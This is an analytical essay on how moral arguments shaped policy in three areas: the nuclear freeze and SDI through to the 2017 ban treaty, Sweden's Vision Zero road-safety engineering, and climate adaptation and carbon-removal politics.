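Over the nine years, Congress provided about $29.5 billion, roughly three-quarters of what the presidents requested. Annual spending on missile defence was just under $1 billion in 1984, before SDI had its own budget, and roughly quadrupled by 1990. Staff of two senators reported in 1987 that SDI had become the largest military research programme in the Defense Department. In March 1987, according to the Congressional Budget Office (1987), the administration wanted about $37 billion for the Pentagon's share of the work from 1988 to 1992, but Congress appropriated about half of that.

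The Belfer Center's *Rush to Failure* estimated that SDI and its successor programmes cost more than $60 billion in the 17 years after Reagan's 1983 speech without producing a workable weapon.

### Did the campaigners help to justify it?

The campaigners wanted fewer weapons, but backers of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) used the campaigners' own moral language to defend a new weapons programme. The evidence supports part of the claim that the moral attack on deterrence helped to create SDI.

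Missile defence had supporters long before the freeze. The official history of the programme, Donald Baucom's *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1989), starts in 1944. The Nuclear Museum traces Reagan's interest to 1967, when he was governor of California and the physicist Edward Teller, a creator of the hydrogen bomb, briefed him at the Livermore weapons laboratory. By the early 1980s, missile defence also had an organised lobby. Time's *Reagan for the Defense* describes High Frontier, a project with money from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. High Frontier argued that existing technology could put more than 400 "killer satellites" into orbit.

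The military had its own reasons. On 11 February 1983, Admiral James Watkins, the head of the navy, told Reagan that the nuclear balance was becoming less stable and that new defensive technology looked promising. The scientific advice was less clear. *Time* reported that a White House task force thought the idea feasible, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* calls the recommendations of the science adviser's panel lukewarm. Secretary of State George Shultz concluded, in an account reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, that none of Reagan's senior advisers had really thought the proposal through.

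The speech had little effect even on the first budget. Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense*, written a year afterwards to defend the programme, pointed out that the government had already projected $1.577 billion for 1985 and added only $200 million, mostly by merging existing programmes. The Heritage Foundation wanted the request to look modest, but the figures make it hard to argue that protesters caused the initial spending. This argument does not extend to the much larger request for 1986, because there is no similar projection to compare it with.

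Other evidence connects SDI directly to the freeze. In a July 1982 letter to Reagan, quoted by Maar, Teller recommended the technology partly as "a uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. A Heritage writer, Gregory Fossedal, predicted that satellite defences would undercut the campaign and make arms control talks "irrelevant". He presented this effect, the moral hazard that critics of protective measures worry about, as an advantage. Pam Solo, a freeze activist, thought the administration had used SDI to take over the movement's moral and political ground.

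The source of the moral language is harder to trace. According to High Frontier's *"Star Wars" and The Art of the Deal?* (2017), Watkins reported that Reagan liked the words "to protect our people not avenge them" and wanted to keep them for his speech. Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* says that Robert McFarlane, an aide who promoted the idea, looked for a senior ally who shared Reagan's moral distaste for deterrence and found Watkins. Reagan and Watkins could have disliked threatening civilians without the bishops' influence, but the bishops' draft had been in the news since the autumn, and the White House was desperate to answer it.

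The best evidence about public support comes from the bishops' own review of events since their letter, in the missile defence section of USCCB's *Excerpts from Report on the Challenge of Peace and Policy Developments 1983-1988* (1988). They accepted that some of SDI's stated aims, such as protecting civilians and moving away from deterrence, matched key themes of their letter. They also wrote that SDI's claim to the moral high ground had "undoubtedly" added to its popularity. The 1983 letter itself contained nothing about missile defence, and so no answer to Reagan, because he spoke only weeks before they published it.

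They answered in 1988 that a moral judgement had to take account of consequences as well as intentions. They asked whether the system would work, whether it would make war more likely while it was being built, and what it would take from the poor. They concluded that research could continue but that the government should not press ahead with deployment. The first draft had called the programme "morally deficient", but they softened the phrase after Cardinal O'Connor of New York objected.

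Gary Bullert (1989) made two good points in reply in *Catholic Bishops and Strategic Defense*, a Heritage Foundation lecture. First, the bishops had admitted they were not technical experts, yet their verdict now depended on which experts they trusted, and they had given administration officials less than a day to brief them. Second, they had adopted the principle that a programme without a clear technical consensus should not take money while other human needs went unmet, which Bullert said would let any controversy end a programme. The principle does favour inaction, but SDI's critics in 1988 included many of the physicists best placed to judge it, so the bishops were relying on more than the existence of a dispute. Their difficulty was that they had condemned the threat on principle and then had to oppose its proposed replacement on engineering grounds.

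Historians disagree about how much SDI hurt the freeze. Frances FitzGerald, who wrote a history of the programme called *Way Out There in the Blue*, considered it Reagan's greatest triumph "as an actor-storyteller". As Kirkus Reviews summarises her argument, SDI immediately disarmed the freeze movement and won votes from both parties despite widespread doubts that it would work. But average support for a freeze in polls was the same in 1983 as in 1982, which doesn't suggest so sudden an effect. Wittner attributes the movement's decline to the Senate's rejection of the freeze, Reagan's re-election in 1984 and a rapid fall in press coverage, and doesn't mention missile defence. Maar does think the campaign could not recover from SDI, but he also cites the Soviet destruction of a Korean airliner in September 1983 and the campaign's dependence on a lukewarm Democratic Party.

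SDI already had a lobby, a budget and an interested president, so the moral critique probably didn't create it. But the critique plausibly made SDI easier to sell to people who disliked deterrence, and harder for the campaigners to attack. A freeze supporter who said it was wrong to threaten millions of civilians could hardly condemn an attempt to stop the missiles. The remaining objections were about feasibility, stability and cost, the kind of technical questions the campaign had succeeded by avoiding.

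### Who gets credit for the 1987 treaty

In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit. He notes that Reagan began saying in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a month after senators announced a freeze resolution. In the autumn of 1983, as protests spread, Reagan told Shultz that if arms control remained an issue, he might meet the Soviet leader at the time and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who recorded Gergen's remark about the dagger, argued in a 1998 book that protest could push the United States towards arms talks.

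The movement's influence on Gorbachev is better documented than its influence on Reagan. Gorbachev often met Western campaigners, including leaders of the freeze, and said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar organisations. Wittner argues that Gorbachev followed their advice when he agreed to remove the missiles from Europe. European protest also mattered early on. History News Network quotes Reagan's recollection that Alexander Haig, his first Secretary of State, wanted talks fairly soon, partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in West Germany.

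Other historians give more weight to Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, and Paul Lettow portrays him as determined to abolish them. Maar objects that this account leaves out domestic politics, and that Reagan's build-up created the protests. Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* quotes John Lewis Gaddis, the Yale historian of the cold war, who wrote that SDI "may well have pushed [the Soviets] over the edge". Archbishop Joseph Ryan, who served Catholics in the US armed forces, argued that the treaty would never have existed if the government had accepted a freeze. A freeze would have stopped the United States from putting into Europe the new missiles that it later traded away.

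Ryan's point is a strong argument against the freeze as a policy, but not against the movement as a source of pressure. The terms of the treaty came from a 1981 American offer, the "zero option", which most observers at the time took for a ploy to stall the talks. The movement more plausibly contributed by making it hard for Western governments to refuse negotiations, so that an offer was available when a Soviet leader willing to accept it came to power.

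### The 2017 ban

The next generation of campaigners stopped seeking a balance between the superpowers. They asked what a nuclear explosion does to people, and whether any hospital or aid agency could cope with the wounded. Three conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014 gathered evidence on those questions. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental groups, used this evidence to press for a complete ban, with support from the Red Cross and physicians' organisations. Doctors were still making this case in December 2026, when IPPNW (2026), an international association of physicians against nuclear war, sent a Finnish neurologist to address the ban treaty's first review conference.

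On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and only the Netherlands voted against. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. It forbids members to make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, which rules out deterrence. The bishops in 1983 had conditionally tolerated deterrence while governments disarmed. The treaty also requires members to help victims of nuclear use and testing. A nuclear-armed state can join only if it gives up its arsenal or commits to a timetable for doing so.

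The humanitarian argument therefore led to a rule in international law and a place for people whom the arms control talks of the 1980s had mostly ignored. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, agreed on an international mechanism to help victims but put off setting up a trust fund to pay for it. According to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026), delegates also adopted a declaration condemning "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and expressed alarm at the modernisation of nuclear arsenals. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

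## Road deaths in Sweden: a moral rule turned into design standards

In the 1990s, Swedish road officials proposed a rule for themselves that was as strict as the ban on nuclear weapons. Under Vision Zero, nobody should die or suffer a serious injury on the roads, and the people who design the roads have to act whenever somebody does. Parliament adopted it in October 1997 by a large majority, and engineers turned it into speed limits, roundabouts and barriers.

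Sweden's goal of zero road deaths began on 26 January 1995, when the infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, visited the Swedish Road Administration. She asked Claes Tingvall, its new director of traffic safety, how many road deaths the country should aim for in the long run. In his memoir *Vision Zero*, which he admits is not objective, Tingvall recalls answering "Zero!" to a silent room. He knew that Uusmann had a background in workplace safety, so he compared the roads to a factory, where an employer may not risk workers' lives for profit. She asked to hear more. That evening, the agency's director general told him that a safety director who talked about zero would not last long in the job.

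Tingvall then presented the idea at the national road safety conference without asking his superiors, and the agency's regional directors were furious. A new director general protected him and had him build a new safety department. Tingvall thinks Vision Zero would never have happened in Sweden if he had followed the agency's rules. The moral claim put his job at risk but also won him a minister's backing, and his career does not seem to have suffered.

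### Where the speed limits come from

The moral premise of *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) is that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Many people would agree, since trading lives for money is the standard example of a taboo trade-off, but road planners routinely made that trade.

Taken literally, the premise could justify banning cars. Tingvall and Haworth used it to work out how fast traffic may go:

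1. People make mistakes, so crashes will keep happening.
2. A crash causes lasting harm only if it puts more force on a body than the body can take.
3. That force depends on the speed, on what hits what, and on how much of the impact the car and the seat belt absorb.
4. Each kind of crash therefore has a highest speed at which people can come away without lasting harm.
5. Planners must find out which crashes are possible on a road. They then either hold traffic to the lowest of the speeds for those crashes or rebuild the road so that the dangerous crash cannot happen.

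The energy of a moving car is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, so a car at 50 km/h carries almost three times as much energy as the same car at 30 km/h. Someone on foot has no protection against it. A car's front end can absorb far more than its doors can, which is why people survive head-on crashes at higher speeds than side impacts. Tingvall and Haworth gave these long-term limits:

| Worst crash the road allows | Highest speed |
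|---|---|
| A car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| A car hits the side of another car | 50 km/h |
| Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| A car hits only the road's own structures | 100 km/h or more |

The figures assume that cars have the best available design and that everyone wears a seat belt. Tingvall's first version also assumed that the driver was sober and kept to the speed limit. Real drivers fell far short of these assumptions, and fewer than 30 percent of car occupants killed in Sweden at the time had been wearing a belt. His team therefore also asked for seat belt reminders in all new cars and for alcohol interlocks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the engine.

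The method changed what planners counted as a safe road. Shortly before he met the minister, Tingvall had happened on a colleague's presentation of a study of roundabouts. Replacing an ordinary junction with a roundabout cut a car occupant's risk of death by more than 90 percent, while crashes with minor injuries hardly changed. Cars in a roundabout still collide, but slowly and at a shallow angle. Tingvall and Haworth accepted that a safe junction might have more crashes than a dangerous one.

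### The designer's duty

Swedish law had placed almost all the responsibility for road safety on drivers. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997), an extract from the transport ministry's memorandum on the policy, pointed out that the traffic ordinance told road users to take care but gave road designers no matching duty. It compared this with other forms of transport, where engineers had started from the premise that no serious accident should happen. In the early 1990s, car drivers in Sweden died at a rate of 5.8 per billion kilometres travelled, against 0.07 on state railways and zero on commercial airlines.

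Sweden's Vision Zero policy introduced a new division of responsibility. Designers are always ultimately responsible for the safety of the system, and road users are responsible for following the designers' rules. If road users break those rules, through ignorance, unwillingness or inability, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths. A driver who speeds is still at fault, but the road agency must also act to prevent deaths from speeding. Belin and colleagues described this as a change from "what can we do?" to "what must we do?"

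The moral demand fell on a few thousand professionals, with little publicity. Belin and colleagues noted that most Swedes blamed bad drivers for road deaths, and that many opposed general measures such as lower speed limits. Tingvall thought it would backfire if an agency that had just accepted unlimited responsibility for people's lives told the public to behave better. He and his colleagues modelled their ethical rules on medicine. One rule required road providers to do everything in their power to prevent death or serious injury, and another required them to apply the best solution known every time. Tingvall later explained that this meant the most effective solution "given the circumstances and available resources", so budgets could still limit what providers had to do.

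The designers' duty never became a general law. Belin later traced the attempts made between 1997 and 2009 to turn it into one. Almost everyone had supported Vision Zero in principle, but road authorities resisted once they saw that the costs of a legal duty would fall on them, and the government rejected the proposal. A European directive made road managers legally responsible for safety on the main international routes. On other roads, a designer who ignores the rule faces little more than professional disapproval. Tingvall now suggests that Sweden may need a legal duty of care.

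### A cable down the middle

The measure that saved the most lives per kilometre was cheap. Sweden had several thousand kilometres of road 13 metres wide, with one broad lane and a wide shoulder in each direction and nothing to stop cars drifting into oncoming traffic. According to *Evaluation of 2+1 roads with cable barriers*, the final report from the state road research institute VTI, these roads made up 14 percent of the main network. In the 1990s, almost 100 people a year died on them, nearly a quarter of all deaths on national roads.

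Tingvall's team proposed repainting these roads as "2+1" roads, which have two lanes in one direction and one in the other. The extra lane switches sides at intervals so that drivers in both directions can overtake, and a flexible steel cable separates the two directions. A 1991 VTI report had already shown how to divide these roads with concrete. Tingvall says that road designers hated the cable version at first. The Road Administration opened the first such road in 1998.

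Vadeby, in *Results*, a summary of VTI's evaluations, gives the before-and-after figures:

- Deaths fell by 77 percent.
- Deaths and serious injuries together fell by 63 percent where the limit was 90 km/h, and by 51 percent where it was 110.
- The total number of crashes with injuries hardly changed, and drivers hit the cable fairly often.
- The average speed of cars rose by about 2 km/h where the limit was 90.

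Safer cars probably account for some of the fall in deaths, but the rate of deaths and serious injuries dropped to about that of motorways, which cost far more to build. Critics of Vision Zero worried early on about moral hazard, predicting that drivers would grow careless if the state took over responsibility for their safety. Drivers did go slightly faster, but the barrier saved many more lives than the extra speed can have taken.

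Motorcyclists feared the cables, but their risk of death or serious injury on 2+1 roads fell by 40 to 50 percent, according to *Road safety measures on Swedish roads* (Löfqvist, 2019), a presentation by an engineer at the transport agency. Löfqvist puts the cost of an ordinary conversion at £325,000 to £500,000 per kilometre, plus about £1,500 a year for upkeep. Sweden had converted about 2,900 kilometres by 2016, which he estimates prevents about 50 deaths a year.

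Sweden also installed speed cameras, and deaths on those roads then fell by 30 percent. In 2008 it reviewed its rural speed limits for the first time since 1971. Vadeby reports that the new limits prevented about 17 deaths a year, 14 of them on roads where the limit fell from 90 to 80 km/h. Sweden also raised the limit on its best motorways from 110 to 120 km/h, and serious injuries there rose by 15 a year. Tingvall and Haworth's limits allow such speeds on roads where side and head-on impacts can't happen, so the extra injuries suggest that the highest of their limits was too high.

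### Deaths before and after 1997

| Year | Road deaths in Sweden |
|---|---|
| 1989 | 904 |
| 1995 | 572 |
| 1996 | 525 (preliminary) |
| 2020 | 204 |
| 2023 | 229 |
| 2024 | 213 |
| 2025 | 203 |

The 2025 figure is the lowest since the Second World War, according to Trafikanalys' official statistics, *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). It equals 1.9 deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, 71 percent below the rate in 2000. That implies a rate of about 6.6 in 2000, or roughly 580 deaths, so more people were dying three years after the vote than in the year before it. This isn't surprising, because Sweden had barely begun to build the barriers. The statisticians have systematically left out suicides since 2010 (there were 21 in 2024), so comparisons with earlier years slightly overstate the improvement.

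Road deaths in Sweden were falling long before Vision Zero. ITF, an intergovernmental transport body, puts the peak at 1,313 deaths in both 1965 and 1966. Belin and colleagues attributed most of the steep fall between 1989 and 1995 to a pause in traffic growth and fewer young drivers. Nobody knows how many people would have died in 2025 without the policy, so evaluations of single measures are much better evidence of its effect than the national trend.

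Norway adopted its own Vision Zero in 2001. In *Innovation and long-term planning in public policy*, Elvik, Nævestad and colleagues (2023) compared the quality of Norway's road safety plans with the number of deaths and serious injuries. They found a statistical link but considered it too noisy to show cause and effect. However, they credit the plans with much broader commitment to road safety among the organisations involved. The first plan, for 2002 to 2005, had no numerical target for deaths and injuries because politicians would not support one, even though every party endorsed the vision.

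Sweden has set a target of at most 133 road deaths in 2030, and it is behind. According to the minutes of a May 2026 meeting at the transport agency (Trafikverket, 2026), measures need to come much faster, and many roads still have no barrier between the two directions. Barriers on rural roads also do little to protect people outside cars. Of the 203 people who died in 2025, 95 were motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists or others not enclosed in a vehicle.

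### One road, judged twice

Cost-benefit analysis and Vision Zero often lead to the same decision, but they differ on roads with little traffic. The road and figures in the following example are invented, though the costs are close to real Swedish ones.

A two-lane road is 20 kilometres long and 13 metres wide, with a limit of 90 km/h, no barrier and 3,000 vehicles a day. On average, one person dies on it every four years and one suffers a serious injury every year. The planners have two ways to make it safer:

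- They can turn it into a 2+1 road for 100 million kronor, which comes to 5 million a year over 40 years with interest, plus 0.4 million a year for upkeep. This would prevent 0.2 deaths and 0.6 serious injuries a year.
- They can lower the limit to 70 km/h. Each trip would take almost four minutes longer, which adds up to about 70,000 hours a year for all drivers. This would prevent 0.15 deaths and 0.5 serious injuries a year.

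The planners value a prevented death at 13 million kronor, a prevented serious injury at 2.4 million and an hour of travel at 150 kronor. The first two values are close to those in the 1997 memorandum, which based them largely on what Swedes were willing to pay for a small cut in their own risk. The barrier's yearly benefit is $0.2 \times 13 + 0.6 \times 2.4 \approx 4.0$ million kronor.

| Option | Deaths in 40 years | Benefit per year (million kronor) | Cost per year (million kronor) | Net |
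|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the road alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build the barrier, keep 90 | 2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | −1.4 |
| No barrier, lower limit to 70 | 4 | 3.2 | 10.5 | −7.3 |

A planner who uses cost-benefit analysis would leave the road alone and spend the money where it does more good. Vision Zero rules out leaving the road alone, because head-on crashes are possible and the limit is above 70 km/h. The planner can either lower the limit or keep it at 90 km/h and spend 100 million kronor on a barrier.

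Small changes would make the two methods agree. The barrier would pass the cost-benefit test if the road carried just over 4,000 vehicles a day, or if the planners valued a life at 20 million kronor instead of 13 million. Real 13-metre roads in the 1990s had about twice as many deaths per kilometre as the hypothetical road, so a barrier on a typical real road would have passed easily. Cost-benefit analysis could have justified most of what Sweden later built, yet Sweden built none of it between the 1991 report and 1998. The moral rule seems to have mattered most in ending that delay.

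Sweden hasn't followed the rule on its quieter roads. Vadeby lists a limit of 80 km/h, and in some cases 90, for two-lane roads where only a rumble strip separates oncoming cars. The 2008 review openly balanced safety against accessibility, the environment and regional differences. Defenders of Vision Zero answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that they accept compromises but treat each one as temporary and unsatisfactory. Similarly, a police force may lack the money to prevent every killing, but nobody sets an ideal number of killings. In their view, the invented road stays on the agency's list until somebody fixes it, whereas the cost-benefit planner sees nothing left to fix.

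### Can aiming for zero cost lives?

Rune Elvik, a road safety researcher at Norway's Institute of Transport Economics, argued in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999) that a very expensive safety programme could cause more deaths than it prevents, because it could make a country poorer and richer people tend to live longer. He estimated that one extra person dies for every 25 million to 317 million Norwegian kroner of lost income. He designed a hypothetical programme that would cut Norway's road deaths from about 300 a year to about 90. At his lowest estimate of the income loss per death, the programme would save 210 people on the roads and cause about 1,355 deaths elsewhere.

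The result depends heavily on how much lost income is assumed to cause one death. At one death per 25 million kroner, the estimate of 1,355 deaths implies that the programme costs the country about 34 billion kroner a year. At the other end of Elvik's range, a loss of that size would cause only about 107 deaths, and the programme would save about 100 lives overall. Elvik claimed only that such harm "cannot be ruled out", and he acknowledged that no study had fully proved that lower income causes the extra deaths. Critics of this kind of calculation add that money spent on barriers is also somebody's income, and that life expectancy depends on how equally a country shares its wealth as well as on the total.

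The general point holds despite these doubts. If a road measure is expensive enough, it takes money from hospitals that would have saved more people, and planners who are forbidden to compare the two can't tell when that happens. Sweden has avoided the problem by starting with cheap measures, whereas Elvik's hypothetical programme included nearly everything at once.

Elvik also argued that a duty to minimise deaths would lead to absurd results, such as a lottery that picks healthy people to die so that their organs can save several others. This is a weaker objection, because Vision Zero doesn't require anyone to minimise deaths in general. It covers what people who run a dangerous system owe its users, and a hospital can have a duty not to harm its patients without having a duty to kill one to save five.

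Elvik's preferred method also has limits. In a later paper, he defined the best use of a road safety measure as the point where its marginal benefits equal its marginal costs, but said that researchers know both too imprecisely to find more than a range. Vision Zero also has some support from Elvik, its best-known critic. He and his colleagues reported in 2023, citing earlier research, that countries with ambitious targets for cutting road deaths and injuries make more progress than countries with modest ones.

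Others object to Vision Zero on ethical grounds. Elvebakk (2005), in *Ethics and transport safety policy*, a report for the same Norwegian institute, asked whether it is the more ethical policy, as its backers claimed. She argued that people accept deaths from skiing or swimming because those who die chose the risk, and that driving is similar. The comparison fails for many victims. A cyclist killed by a speeding car did not choose the driver's speed, and most people who travel by road have no safer way to get to work. The comparison works better for a sober driver alone on an empty road who would rather not wear a belt. In that case, the designers do override a personal choice.

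### The slogan in American cities

In 2014 New York became the first American city to adopt Vision Zero, and many others followed. Tingvall's team had stopped relying mainly on policing and had made designers responsible for safety. Critics say much of New York's effort went into policing. Do Lee, who studied the city's food delivery cyclists, counted 923 electric bicycles that police confiscated in 2017 and nearly 1,800 criminal court summonses, mostly for immigrant workers whose bicycles had caused few injuries. A worker who misses the court date faces arrest. Officers also kept stopping people for minor offences such as a broken tail light, which have little to do with how fast a car hits a pedestrian.

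These figures show who bore the burden of enforcement, but not whether the city's streets became safer. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) put American road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or about 11 per 100,000 people, more than five times the Swedish rate. The national total includes places that never adopted the policy, but it gives an idea of how far the United States is from Sweden.

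The moral language had a different effect in the United States, where many people distrust the police. Adonia Lugo, an anthropologist and cycling advocate, objected that campaigners there presented Vision Zero as the only ethical choice to shame politicians. She thought this also silenced residents who had good reasons to oppose it, and she had seen cycling campaigners dismiss all opponents as selfish homeowners. When Portland, Oregon, consulted community groups about its Vision Zero plan, they opposed higher fines and police checkpoints for drunk drivers, mainly because they feared racial profiling.

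## Climate change: what a moral claim did to adaptation and to its own advocates

Swedish planners could start from a moral rule and work out what each stretch of road needed. Climate campaigners made a similarly strong moral claim, but they had no equivalent of the cable barrier, because nearly every use of coal, oil and gas emits the carbon dioxide that warms the planet. Governments can cut these emissions, and they can also adapt to a warmer climate with sea walls, heat plans and hardier crops. For years, many campaigners treated adaptation as giving up.

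### The taboo on adaptation

Al Gore, who became US vice-president the following January, wrote in his 1992 book *Earth in the Balance* that believing people can adapt to almost anything is "a kind of laziness" and an "arrogant faith in our ability to react in time". These are criticisms of a person's character, so evidence that a sea wall works can't answer them.

The 1992 UN climate convention accepted that countries would need both to cut emissions and to adapt. But according to Green European Journal, many people saw adaptation as defeatist, since planning for it seemed to admit that emission cuts might fail. Gore did use engineering arguments for emission cuts, his preferred remedy. When his film came out, RealClimate (2006), a blog by climate scientists, noted that he kept calling climate change a moral issue while drawing on research that showed the technology to cut emissions already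 existed.

Roger Pielke, a policy researcher at the University of Colorado, was one of the main critics of this attitude. In February 2007, he and three colleagues published "Lifting the Taboo on Adaptation" in *Nature*. According to ASU News' *Scientists say humans must adapt to global warming*, they argued that building resilient societies would do more for people on a warming planet than emission cuts alone.

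Pielke (2005), in *Misdefining "climate change"*, had already described an exchange over malaria that shows how the taboo worked. Indur Goklany, a US government analyst, calculated that 8.8 billion people would be at risk of malaria in the 2080s even without climate change. Warming would add at most 323 million, so stopping all further warming would reduce the number at risk by at most 3.5 percent. Bed nets, insecticide and better care could halve malaria's toll of a million deaths a year for $1.25 billion a year or less, while the emission cuts under discussion would cost rich countries about $280 billion a year by 2050. David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, replied that there was "no real choice" between acting on climate change and acting on poverty and disease.

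King had a point, because emission cuts do much more than reduce malaria and it is unfair to weigh their whole cost against that one benefit. But he treated the comparison as a taboo trade-off, without disputing the figures or saying what a government with limited money should do first.

Supporting adaptation damaged the reputations of those who did it. Grist's *The adaptation trap and the nonskeptical delayers like Roger Pielke* challenged Pielke to name the concentration of carbon dioxide he would aim for and explain how he would reach it. It called anyone who couldn't or wouldn't answer a "delayer-1000", someone whose policies would let the concentration reach 1,000 parts per million. The question was fair to ask of someone who gave advice on climate policy, but the label grouped a man who accepted the science with people who wanted to do nothing. Pielke called people in his position "nonskeptical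 heretics" in *LA Times on Adaptation* (Pielke, 2008) and complained that people assumed anyone who supports adaptation must be giving up on emission cuts.

Experiments give that assumption little support. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, found no evidence that discussing adaptation made people less willing to cut emissions or less concerned about the climate. In their first experiment, political moderates who read about adaptation even gave climate change a higher priority, but this did not happen in the second.

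Gore changed his mind too. "I used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention," he told *The Economist* in 2008, in a passage reprinted in Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* (2008). He still argued in moral terms, saying that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. The moral framing had worked against adaptation when the only duty people saw was to stop polluting, but it favoured adaptation once they also saw a duty to those whom the pollution was already harming.

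### Why the money is still missing

In November 2026, the UN Environment Programme estimated that developing countries will need about $305 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. Global Issues' *The world is not ready* (2026) reports that they received between $28.2 and $31.7 billion in international public money in 2024, about a tenth of the estimated need and only a billion dollars more than the year before. Governments agreed in 2025 to triple the money by 2035, which would bring it to between $85 and $120 billion a year and cover 20 to 29 percent of the need.

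Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) also puts the need at $420 billion a year by 2035. The two estimates probably differ only by inflation, because $120 billion is 29 percent of $420 billion.

Gore gave up the taboo in 2008, so it cannot explain most of a gap this large in 2026. Economic reasons seem stronger. Cutting emissions in India also benefits Germany, while a sea wall in Bangladesh protects only Bangladesh, so a self-interested donor will prefer to pay for emission cuts. Private investors have even less reason to fund adaptation, because a sea wall earns no revenue, unlike a solar farm. Mail & Guardian puts private money for adaptation at about $5 billion a year and reports that it might reach $50 billion if governments took on some of the risk.

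Pielke's 2005 paper gives another explanation, which is harder to separate from the moral one. The UN convention defines climate change as change caused by human activity, on top of natural variation. A country seeking international money for flood defences could therefore get only the share that matched the extra harm from human-caused warming, and had to find another funder for the rest. Calculating that share was so expensive that, in practice, the poorest countries could almost never use the fund meant for them.

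Pielke tested the logic of the definition by asking his students to imagine a world with exactly the same warming as ours, caused by a slightly brighter sun. In every class, someone began by saying that this world would need no new policy because the change was natural. Someone else would then point out that people on the coast would still want wind-resistant houses and hurricane insurance.

If a brighter sun had caused the warming, the floods would be the same but nobody would be to blame for them. The treaty's definition separates harm that somebody caused from harm that just happened, as a moral judgement would. Pielke did not try to explain why the negotiators chose it, though he suggested that they may have wanted to avoid duplicating existing aid for development and disasters. The definition made adaptation look like a pure cost of failing to cut emissions. In 2008, he predicted that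 adaptation would remain "a poorly funded niche topic" as long as governments thought of it that way.

### Kevin Rudd's great moral challenge

In March 2007, Kevin Rudd, then leader of Australia's opposition Labor Party, called climate change "the great moral challenge of our generation". He won the election that November. On the day he took office, he approved ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which rich countries promised to limit their emissions.

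The main policy that followed was an emissions trading scheme. Large polluters would need a permit for every tonne they emitted, and the government would reduce the number of permits over time. The target was to cut emissions by 5 percent from 2000 levels by 2020, or by up to 25 percent if other countries agreed to a strong deal. The Senate rejected the scheme in August 2009. Labor then negotiated a compromise with the opposition leader, Malcolm Turnbull, but his party voted by a margin of one to replace him with Tony Abbott, who opposed it.

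The Senate voted again the next day, 2 December. Two of Turnbull's senators supported the scheme, and it would have passed if the five Greens had joined them. The Greens voted against it because they thought the target was too weak and the payments to polluters too generous. Here too, moral conviction seems to have made compromise harder, and committed advocates of climate action helped to defeat the only scheme on offer.

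On 27 April 2010, Rudd postponed the scheme until at least the end of 2012 and blamed the opposition and slow progress in other countries. Less than six months earlier, he had attacked politicians who wanted Australia to wait for the rest of the world.

Newspoll, the polling company whose results appeared in *The Australian*, had surveyed voters in mid-April and did so again within days of the announcement:

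| | Mid-April 2010 | 30 April to 2 May 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with Rudd | 50% | 39% |
| Would vote Labor first | 43% | 35% |
| Labor's share against the opposition, after preferences | 54% | 49% |

Labor replaced Rudd with his deputy, Julia Gillard, on 24 June.

The timing suggests the reversal was a cause, but it was not the only bad news that week. The government had just dropped a promise to build childcare centres, raised the tax on tobacco and was still dealing with the failure of a home insulation programme in which four young workers died. On 2 May, too late to affect most of the poll, Rudd announced a new tax on mining profits, which mining companies attacked in advertisements over the following weeks. Many of his colleagues also disliked how he ran the government, and he had no strong faction to protect him. Labor was ahead again by 52 to 48 in the last Newspoll before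 his party removed him, so bad polls alone don't explain his removal.

Public support for climate action was already falling when Rudd dropped his policy. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, asks people every year whether the country should act on global warming now even at significant cost, and the share who agreed fell from 68 percent in 2006 to 46 percent in 2010. Dropping the policy still lost him support, which suggests that much of the damage was to his credibility. If he had sold the scheme as the cheapest way to cut emissions, he could have called the delay a change of plan. But he had called it a moral duty, and psychologists have since found in experiments that people see leaders who abandon a moral position as more hypocritical than those who abandon a practical one.

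### Capturing carbon and reflecting sunlight

The old worry about adaptation returned when researchers proposed removing carbon dioxide from the air or cooling the planet directly. Opponents fear moral hazard, because a government that expects to do either later has less reason to cut emissions now. Direct air capture uses large filters to take carbon dioxide out of the air, and operators can then store it underground. Solar geoengineering would reflect a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles high in the atmosphere, which would cool the planet without removing any carbon dioxide.

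This fear has helped stop research. In 2021, Harvard scientists planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a solar geoengineering experiment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with environmental groups, partly because the technology might weaken efforts to reach zero emissions. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.

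Sloot and Bostrom (2024) asked in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture* whether such a fear also turns the public against carbon capture. They surveyed 2,891 American internet users, who answered a few questions to get past a website's paywall. Everyone read a short introduction to direct air capture. Some then read that it was essential for stopping global warming, others that the need for it depended on how far countries cut emissions, and the rest read nothing about the need for it. The researchers also varied whether the text described capture as removing past emissions, future emissions or neither, which made nine groups.

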